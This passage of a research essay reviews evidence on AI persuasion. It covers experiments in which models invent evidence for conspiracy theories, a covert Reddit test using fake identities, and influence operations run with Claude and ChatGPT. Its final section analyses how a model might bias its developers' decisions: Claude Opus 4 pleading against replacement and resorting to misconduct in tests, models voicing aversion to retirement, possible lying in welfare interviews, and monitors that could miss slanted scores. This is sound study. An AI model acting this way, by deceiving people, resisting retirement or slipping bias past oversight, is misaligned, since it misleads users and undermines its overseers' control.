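The evidence that effects on opinions and effects on signing are completely unrelated is weaker. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval around the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so chance error would hide part of any real relationship. The poor performance of facts about the issue is better evidence, because it comes from comparing a strategy known to change opinions with several others in a large sample.

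All these actions were also easy, and people took them minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the results may not extend to more demanding behaviour such as getting vaccinated. They suggest that a campaign's main difficulty may be getting people to talk to a model rather than choosing what the model should do.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories and for them

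*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a model with sufficiently good evidence could change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. In experiments with more than 2,000 people, belief in the theory under discussion fell by about 20% on average. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that the reduction lasted for two months and was smaller but still present among people for whom the theory was central to their worldview. Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little against conspiracy theories, because believers want the theories to be true.

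A 20% fall is relative to people's starting rating, so a rating of 80 out of 100 would fall to 64. A typical believer therefore became less certain but still leaned towards believing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

The models may have succeeded in those conversations because they were arguing for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automatic check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

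The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth tested newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the models' claims supporting the theories that were false.

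| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the models were about equally good at raising and lowering belief. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims.

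Such corrections also worked on average. In the first experiment they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But people received the corrections immediately, and the researchers told them that the model had misled them. Outside an experiment, someone whom a chatbot misleads may never receive a correction.

GPT-5.2, which is missing from the table, mostly refused to promote the theories. When told to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. The other companies' models usually did as the researchers asked, so GPT-5.2's resistance is not standard among leading models.

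The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The lack of a control group makes each change slightly less certain, but doesn't affect the comparison between arguing for and against a theory. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results don't show that a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory to believe it.

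### Whether facts or fluency do the work

After the 2024 study, Pennycook said in an MIT Sloan statement that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, provided it addresses what people believe. The 2026 results support the narrower conclusion that claims can persuade people if they look like evidence, whether or not they are true, since people can't easily check them during a conversation.

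That does not mean that fluent writing is enough to persuade people. The same model was presumably as fluent when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, so comparing the two shows little about the effect of fluency. Lin and colleagues' ban on facts is a better test, because a model can still write well without them. Under the ban, the model became much less persuasive. The ban may also have made the replies worse in other ways, as Chen and colleagues objected, but the result suggests that specific claims account for some of the persuasion.

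The authority of AI does not seem to be the main reason these conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

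When researchers instructed GPT-4o to be accurate, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, but its ability to argue against them barely changed. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of standard GPT-4o's.

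True statements can also mislead. A model can mention a real government secret, leave out the context and let the reader infer a much larger plot. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the second experiment, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Among the newer models, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok and raised belief at least as much. Neither comparison isolates the effect of false claims, because the more accurate conversations may have differed in other ways and the newer models differ in more than accuracy. Together, though, they make it unlikely that a model needs many false claims to mislead people.

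The evidence is less clear on whether people prefer the misleading version. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The paper's abstract presents this as a general finding, but in its analysis of all four experiments, participants rated the arguments against the theories higher.

Arguments against the theories did have two advantages. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. They also had a much larger effect on what people were willing to tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued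 against it. The share rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with doubtful claims when their reputation is at stake. The researchers did not let anyone publish the posts, for ethical reasons, so this again measures what people intend to do. In the petition experiments, models got people to act on causes they already supported, whereas here many people had come to believe a theory more strongly and were still reluctant to repeat it in public.

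## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In one covert test on real users, language models appeared more persuasive than people, but nobody has shown a comparable effect on an election or a public debate. Campaigns and propagandists already use the models. Most of the influence operations that AI companies described in 2026 reached few real people, and observers disagree about what to infer from this about the models' persuasive power.

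### The covert test on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers are drawn to the forum because posters themselves report when someone has persuaded them.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the forum without telling its users or moderators, and it became public in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas. The researchers compared a generic version, a version trained on the forum's style and a personalised version. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the personalised version used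 a separate AI to search the original poster's history for clues to traits such as age, race, gender, location and politics.

The personalised version reportedly succeeded 18% of the time and the generic version 17%, compared with about 3% for human users. These rates don't match the totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, which give a rate of 7.7%. The Decoder also reports that the AI versions did three to six times as well as people, so even the weakest of the three succeeded about 9% of the time. Since that is still above 7.7%, the researchers must have counted something other than all comments, perhaps whole discussions. A rate of 7.7% is about two and a half times the human one, but the two are comparable only if the human figure also counts comments.

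The best-known result ranks the AI accounts among individual users. Linch puts them at the 98th percentile, and The Decoder puts the personalised version at the 99th. The ranking depends on which users the researchers include. A user who commented only once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that comment won a delta, so requiring a minimum number of comments could change the percentile.

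Many of the AI comments relied on invented identities, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a former surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. This was manipulation as well as persuasion, because it deceived people about who was speaking. Apparently only the personalised version used these identities, and it did just one point better than the generic version. If that is right, the false identities did little to make the comments more persuasive.

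The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting their data. They had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project leader, but judged any harm minor and did not require the team to withhold the results. Reddit announced legal demands against the researchers, and the team decided not to publish.

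The team withdrew the study because of how it had treated people, not because anyone had found a mistake in it. But because the study is unpublished, outsiders can't check its result, how the researchers chose the discussions, or which human users they compared with the AI accounts. The comparison also wasn't randomized. Human users choose which posts to answer and when, so the AI accounts might have answered sooner or replied to authors who were easier to persuade.

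The test does avoid one weakness of the laboratory experiments, because nobody paid these people to talk and they didn't know that anyone was studying them. But they had come to the forum to hear objections, so the result is tentative evidence that a model can persuade strangers who want a debate, and little evidence that it can persuade other people.

### OpenAI's test on the same kind of posts

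OpenAI had already tested its models on material from r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. According to its *o1 system card*, the company collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings.

Each model's score is the probability that evaluators would rate a randomly chosen reply by the model above a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored 50.2%, GPT-4o scored 78.1%, and the released version of o1-preview, the newest, scored 81.8%. OpenAI calls these scores percentiles and would treat a score above 95 as clearly superhuman.

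Linch, who says the Zurich accounts also ran on GPT-4o, takes the gap between 78 and 98 as a sign that laboratory tests fail to draw out the models' full ability. On this view, the model did better on the live forum because nothing there limited it.

The two figures measure different things, though. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared an account's success rate with individual people's. If the ratings of human and GPT-4o replies followed bell curves of equal width, a 78% chance of winning one comparison would place the average GPT-4o reply above about 86% of human replies. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI defined its percentile.

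The tests differed in other ways. OpenAI used human replies that had already proved persuasive, which is a higher standard than the average user's record. Its evaluators judged arguments about someone else's opinion, and a reply can impress an evaluator without changing the mind of the person who holds that opinion. The Zurich accounts could invent personal experience. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the gap is weak evidence that laboratory tests underestimate the models.

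### Texting voters in Wisconsin

The best-documented attempt to persuade voters through conversation took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a political group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired a company called Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts introduced the sender as a "virtual assistant" and invited questions about Taylor's record.

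Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 of them, or roughly 0.9%, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes these responses as more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, but some respondents may have written only a few words.

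Taylor won by a large margin, but neither the group nor Convos has offered a measurement of how many votes the texts changed. Hypothetically, if one in 25 of the 10,000 people who answered had switched to Taylor, as in the American experiment on presidential candidates, she would have gained about 400 votes. At one in ten, the rate in Canada and Poland, she would have gained 1,000.

A campaign could measure part of the effect by not texting a random share of its list. American states record who voted, though not for whom, so comparing the two groups would show whether the texts raised turnout. A survey of both groups could show whether people who received texts were more likely to prefer the candidate.

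The assistant may also have been less persuasive than the models in the experiments. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant uses only information from the client, unlike general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This might keep it accurate, but it would also limit the facts it could offer a sceptical voter.

Convos sells campaigns information about voters as well as persuasion. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos's other co-founder, Andrew Missey, contrasts open-ended conversations with the usual block of text and a link. Carroll told KSL that the company also reports which questions and frustrations come up most often. CBS News similarly found campaigns using AI texts mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. A campaign might reasonably pay for that information even if the conversations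 changed few votes.

### Covert influence operations

Other users hide both the AI and the people behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

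| Operation | What Claude helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that looked spontaneous | One |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Tools for running about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Messages impersonating a real activist | Two |
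| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and posts | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports by a front organisation and speeches for the United Nations | Three |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for daily broadcasts | Four |
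| Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

Claude made this content cheaper to produce, but Anthropic found that most of it attracted little or no attention from real people. The French agency's network was among the largest, with about 70 websites and over 250 accounts to comment on their articles, but it seems to have had hardly any readers. The operations that did reach a real audience used radio stations and state broadcasters that people already followed.

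OpenAI found much the same in two reports. The first, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posted complaints that data centres were raising American electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One. The company depends on data centres, so it has a stake in how people see opponents of data centres, but it acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

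The second, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes a more elaborate scheme built around a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, most of which had few views. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three because its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

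Reaching people through a real news outlet can work better. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. The operatives first had to persuade editors, whose readers would then trust the stories because of where they appeared.

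The companies' reports give an incomplete picture of how well such operations work. Anthropic can see how an operation uses Claude, but must rely on public information once the content appears elsewhere. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect the bans. Neither company can monitor people who run open models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises locally run Chinese models.

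### Letters to legislators and comments to regulators

A campaign can also try to influence officials directly. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the others, and each took a position on a policy issue. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reported that legislators were less likely to answer the machine-written emails, but by less than two percentage points.

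The experiment shows that GPT-3 could pass for a constituent, but not that it could change a legislator's position, since offices routinely answer letters, often without the legislator's involvement. Later models write better, so the small gap may have closed since then.

The same method works on public consultations. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had GPT-2 write 1,001 comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. He submitted them to the official website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and later told the authorities which ones were his. Like the emails to legislators, the comments did not need to be especially well argued, because an official who counts letters or comments may conclude that many people hold a view when one person wrote them all.

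A recent case is less clear. Anthropic found that an operator it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator wanted them to sound like independent witnesses and made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic reports in its overview that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its detailed account that it could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The case is therefore better evidence that the operator tried to influence people than that it succeeded.

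### The US midterm elections of 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a much larger test of AI, but mainly of its use in adverts. Spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to Erika Fowler, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

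In Michigan, for example, the Republican Mike Rogers released a video showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released one showing James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both Democrats won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that such adverts may have failed because they were often absurd, and that effective adverts tend to be "true stories told by real people".

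But losing candidates can run effective adverts. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, so an advert could have gained its candidate a point and still left that candidate far behind. Measuring the adverts' effect would require comparing voters who saw them with similar voters who did not. The lack of such a comparison also weakens the more general claim in the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that AI disinformation did little because voters are discerning.

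Covert foreign activity also appears to have had little effect. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but CNA reports that these efforts seemed minimal overall. The network analysis firm Graphika examined three groups of accounts linked to China and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that some attempts may not have been discovered yet. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published after the vote, still listed the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

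AI adverts and foreign operations are therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on the 2026 election. The election provides much less evidence about the effect of political conversations with a chatbot, because few voters seem to have had them.

### Why a strong effect may add up to little

Simon accepts that the models are persuasive when people talk to them, but doubts that this will make as much difference as some claim. Combined with the evidence so far, his argument runs as follows:

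1. The experiments measure the effect on people who have agreed to a conversation.
2. Outside experiments, few people will agree to one.
3. Many people already hold firm views, which are harder to change.
4. Much of any change wears off.
5. The average effect on a whole population is therefore small.

The first premise is true of every experiment on conversations with voters, and the reply rate in Wisconsin supports the second. The evidence for the third is mixed. Americans' views of Trump and Harris moved less than Canadians' and Poles' views of their candidates, but models weakened conspiracy beliefs that people considered central to their worldview. The follow-up to the experiments with debaters gives good support to the fourth premise, because the models' effect had fallen to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months.

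The average effect on a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the lasting effect on each of them. Suppose a campaign offers voters a conversation, 2% accept, and the lasting effect on those who accept is 1.9 points. The average shift across all the voters is then 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.038 points. An advert that reaches half of the voters, with a lasting effect of only 0.2 points on each, produces an average shift of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, more than twice as much.

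Changing one assumption at a time shows what it would take for the conversation to match the advert:

| Assumption | In the example | Needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who accept a conversation | 2% | 5.3% |
| Lasting effect of the conversation | 1.9 points | 5 points |
| Share of voters the advert reaches | 50% | 19% |
| Lasting effect of the advert | 0.2 points | 0.076 points |

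The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because adverts' effects fade too and few studies follow them for months. If the advert's lasting effect were 0.05 points, the conversation would have the larger average effect. But at Wisconsin's reply rate of 0.9%, the average shift from conversations would fall to about 0.017 points. If 2% of voters took part, even an effect of 3.3 points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point effect, would produce an average shift of only 0.066 points.

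Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those costs, a campaign using a language model would persuade between a third more people and about twice as many on the same budget. This advantage is much smaller than one might expect from the near-zero cost of generating text, and it disappears once the campaign has spoken to everyone who is willing to talk.

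Linch looks at AI's effects rather than its reach, and argues with moderate uncertainty that if AI persuaded people as well in the world as it does in experiments, its influence should be much easier to see than it is. Tadepalli poses the same puzzle in the title of a post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

This reasoning counts more strongly against large effects than small ones. If AI had moved millions of votes, someone would probably have noticed a change in the polls that known causes didn't explain. But no one could detect a shift of 0.04 points in an election result, or even half a point, without a controlled comparison.

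### Three replies to the sceptics

AI's influence on elections appears small today, but it may grow because campaigns have barely started using it. Two-way AI texting is new, and Republican strategists told KPBS that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in adverts. One of them, Brendan Steinhauser, expects viewers to be unable to recognise AI adverts by 2028. But better technology won't necessarily make people more willing to discuss politics with a campaign's software.

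Successful persuasion may also go unnoticed. The people who argued with the Zurich accounts reportedly noticed nothing for four months, and outsiders know about the experiment only because the researchers revealed it. In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. This combined a persuasive model with a trusted person's identity, so the operators did not have to get strangers to reply. Anthropic does not report whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

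Whoever runs a secret campaign can hide its source more easily than a large change in public opinion. The possibility of secret campaigns is therefore a better reason to worry about attempts to persuade a few well-chosen people, such as an editor or an official, than to suspect that AI has secretly moved whole electorates.

Linch also suggests that researchers and current users may not be getting the most out of the models. Researchers face ethical limits that a propagandist does not, and published studies often use models that are no longer the best available. However, better persuasion makes a large difference only if enough people take part. In the invented example, doubling the lasting effect to 3.8 points would raise the average shift only to 0.076 points, still less than the advert's.

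The argument about reach does not apply to the chatbots people already use, because users start those conversations themselves. If 40% of voters discussed politics with such a chatbot and it shifted each of them by a lasting 0.25 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.1 points, the same as the advert's. The direction would depend on the chatbot's answers. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Nobody has yet measured whether everyday answers like these change how people vote.

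## Whether models sway their own developers' decisions

A chatbot can sway an election only if large numbers of people talk to it, but an AI company's staff already talk to its model every day. A few of them decide how much computing power it gets and when to release or retire it. In the documented cases, Anthropic has granted small requests from models, and users' protests led OpenAI to restore a model it had withdrawn. None of these cases shows a model persuading its developer to make a major decision. A model could have more effect by giving biased advice that staff rely on, and this would be much harder to notice.

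### Four premises

The concern that a model could sway its own developer depends on four premises:

1. The model's outputs lean towards some outcome for the model itself or for its kind of work.
2. Staff rely on its advice when they make decisions.
3. Its persuasive skill carries over to people who know the subject, talk to it repeatedly and have reason to be wary.
4. Nobody checks the decision independently.

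If all four are true, the model will shift some decisions in the direction it leans. This can happen without a plan, because the lean could come from the text the model learned from or from how its developer trained it, as in Sam Altman's concern about persuasion with no intention behind it.

The third premise matters less when staff use a model's scores directly. For example, a model that rates proposals can affect the result even if nobody reads its reasons, whereas a model that argues for more computing power has to convince a manager.

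### How a small bias changes funding

Suppose an AI company asks its model to score 100 research proposals and funds the 50 with the highest scores. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Twenty of the proposals would give the model a larger role in the company's work. These 20 are as good as the others on average, so about 10 of them should get funding.

Now suppose the model scores each of those 20 proposals 3 points too high. Because the company still funds only 50, the score needed for funding rises by about 0.6 points. The average favoured proposal is then 2.4 points above the threshold, and about 59.5% of the 20 pass, so the company funds about 12 of them instead of 10 without any persuasive conversation. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the bias.

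| Bias in favour of the 20 | Favoured proposals funded (of 20) | Other proposals funded (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 points | 11.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 points | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 6 points | 13.7 | 36.3 |

Two extra proposals would be hard to notice. With an unbiased model, chance would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points between the average scores of the 20 proposals and the other 80. An auditor who combined six such rounds would have a more than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, but would still have to show that the favoured proposals did not deserve their higher scores.

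The effect would also grow if each round of proposals resembled the work the company funded in the previous round. The favoured kind of work would rise from 20% of the proposals to about 24% of the funded work after one round, 28% after two and 33% after three. A company could prevent this by deciding in advance how much to spend on each kind of work.

### What models express about their own retirement

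The best-documented bias concerns retirement, when a developer withdraws a model from service. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) summarises tests from the Claude 4 system card, the company's report on those models' abilities and risks. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 pleaded with decision-makers for its continued existence when it was about to be replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it resorted to misconduct, which goes beyond persuasion into coercion or sabotage.

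The tests show that the model makes such pleas, but not whether they work. The decision-makers were fictional, so no real manager read a plea and decided what to do. The scenarios also centred on the model's replacement, unlike most of a model's ordinary work.

Anima Labs, a non-profit research institute that campaigns to preserve models, has collected 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. In this archive, called Still Alive, all current Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, and they did so with interviewers of very different dispositions.

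In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) writes that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement, and that newer models are significantly less so. Claude Opus 4, for example, described "a tightening" at the thought of its conversations ending. The lab's founders did not review the essay before publication.

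Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that damage them. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to respond differently. The company wrote in 2025 that part of the solution was to train models to relate to retirement more positively. Either process could produce calmer answers, so the interviews can't show which occurred, or whether anything other than the answers has changed.

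A model's answers may also be untruthful. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude model, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that it might be hard to stop the model from sometimes lying in interviews about its welfare. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers depend on the context, on whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and on how much it trusts the company.

These interviews provide some support for the first premise, but only for one subject. How strongly a model says it wants to continue when asked about its retirement may not predict whether it scores research proposals fairly or consistently favours those that use models like itself. A developer could test for this bias directly by writing pairs of proposals that differ only in whether they benefit the model, and comparing the scores.

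### How far staff rely on the model

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

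The 26% figure measures who carries out the work, not who decides what work to do. A programmer can leave most of a task to Claude without ever asking it which project should get more computing power. Supervisors can also reject the model's output, and the figure doesn't measure how often they do.

This is the best-known measure of how much Anthropic relies on Claude, but it depends partly on Claude's judgement. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure will be too high if Claude overrates its contribution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the measure as a prototype that draws on internal records such as messages on Slack, the company's chat system.

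A comparison of research choices comes closer to testing the second premise. Anthropic compared its best model with human researchers at picking the next step in a research session, according to a gentic.news summary of an essay the company published in June 2026. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. According to the same summary, people were still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

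Based on those results, a researcher who always followed the model's suggestion would do better than one who always ignored it. Relying on the model is therefore reasonable, but people have less reason to question advice that usually turns out well, which may make a small bias harder to catch. Even if the model gives good advice on research steps, it may not be impartial about decisions that affect its own future.

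Staff may overestimate how much the model helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. But Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that the effect was to less than double the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR later estimated that AI made the company's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

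These estimates cover different periods and measure different things. Someone can write code four times as fast and still wait just as long for a code review or for an experiment to finish, so large gains in individual output could speed up research by less. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, questions the use of staff surveys as evidence and cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from them. Employees who overrate a model's help might also give too much weight to its advice, although the poll didn't cover that.

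### Whether persuasion works on informed and wary people

Models were more persuasive than debaters and professional canvassers, but the people they persuaded were members of the public discussing national policy with a stranger. AI researchers know far more about the decisions they face, use the same model for months, and know that it makes mistakes. Earlier experiments offer some evidence on how much each of these differences matters.

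Knowledge seems to protect people a little against persuasion by models, since the models' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. An AI researcher knows much more about training models than a well-informed member of the public knows about pension policy, so the protection could be stronger inside an AI company.

Repeated contact can also make people more resistant, as it did in the quiz with bonuses, where Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank over successive questions. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. A company's model is presumably right much more often, so its users would have fewer reasons to become cautious.

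Warning people that a model will try to persuade them doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from being swayed. Voters in the election experiments knew this, and on average they still moved towards the candidate they had opposed. The result may not apply to developers, though, because the voters had little to lose by changing their minds in a survey, while a manager who wastes a research budget may be held responsible.

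None of these experiments tested an AI company's employees or asked anyone to decide a model's future. Unlike the participants, employees can ask a model the same question in several ways and see whether its advice changes. But many of them chose to work on AI because they believe in it, so they may be receptive to advice that recommends more of it.

A developer could test the third premise on its own staff by giving reviewers appraisals written by the model, randomly making some of them more favourable, and recording which proposals the reviewers would fund. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 60%, as in the invented example, the company would need about 390 proposals with altered appraisals and the same number without. A large company might make enough small decisions for this test, but it retires too few models to study retirement in the same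 way.

### Who checks the decisions

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence) were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

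This monitoring might not detect biased advice. Scoring a proposal is a normal thing for an agent to do, and a score that is 3 points too high doesn't look suspicious on its own. Mint reports that Anthropic also designed the system to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so it might eventually detect a consistent bias. To do that, it would need an independent standard to compare the scores with.

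People have limited time to supply such a standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Asking another copy of Claude to review the work would be faster, but the copy might share the bias. A colleague who consults the model before giving a second opinion might share it too.

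The fourth premise is nevertheless too strong for Anthropic, because outsiders already examine some of its conclusions. METR's review criticised the company's argument about automated research and its use of surveys. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

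Outside evaluators who study safety claims may never look at how the company divides its research budget. Even a partial check would help. In the funding example, if people who had not seen the model's scores assessed half of the proposals, the bias would give the favoured work about one extra place instead of two.

Models express preferences about their own retirement, and at least one developer relies heavily on its model. The other two premises, that these preferences affect ordinary advice and that persuasion works on staff as it does on the public, are less certain. Companies' past decisions about their older models provide a different kind of evidence, because some of those models had expressed preferences about the outcome.

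### Requests that Anthropic invited

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who has them can run it again. The company also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

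Anthropic gave four reasons for the new policy. Some models had behaved dangerously in tests when they faced replacement, users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. The fourth reason, which it called the most speculative, was that the models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

Claude Opus 4's pleas probably contributed to this policy as evidence of a problem, rather than as arguments that convinced anyone the model deserved to stay. Anthropic cited them, along with the misconduct, as an example of the risks that retirement creates, and described the promise to keep the weights as a small, low-cost step. It later scheduled Opus 4 for retirement from its API, the service through which programmers use its models, on 15 June 2026.

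In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral feelings about its retirement, but it asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to a particular model. In response, Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a page of guidance for those users.

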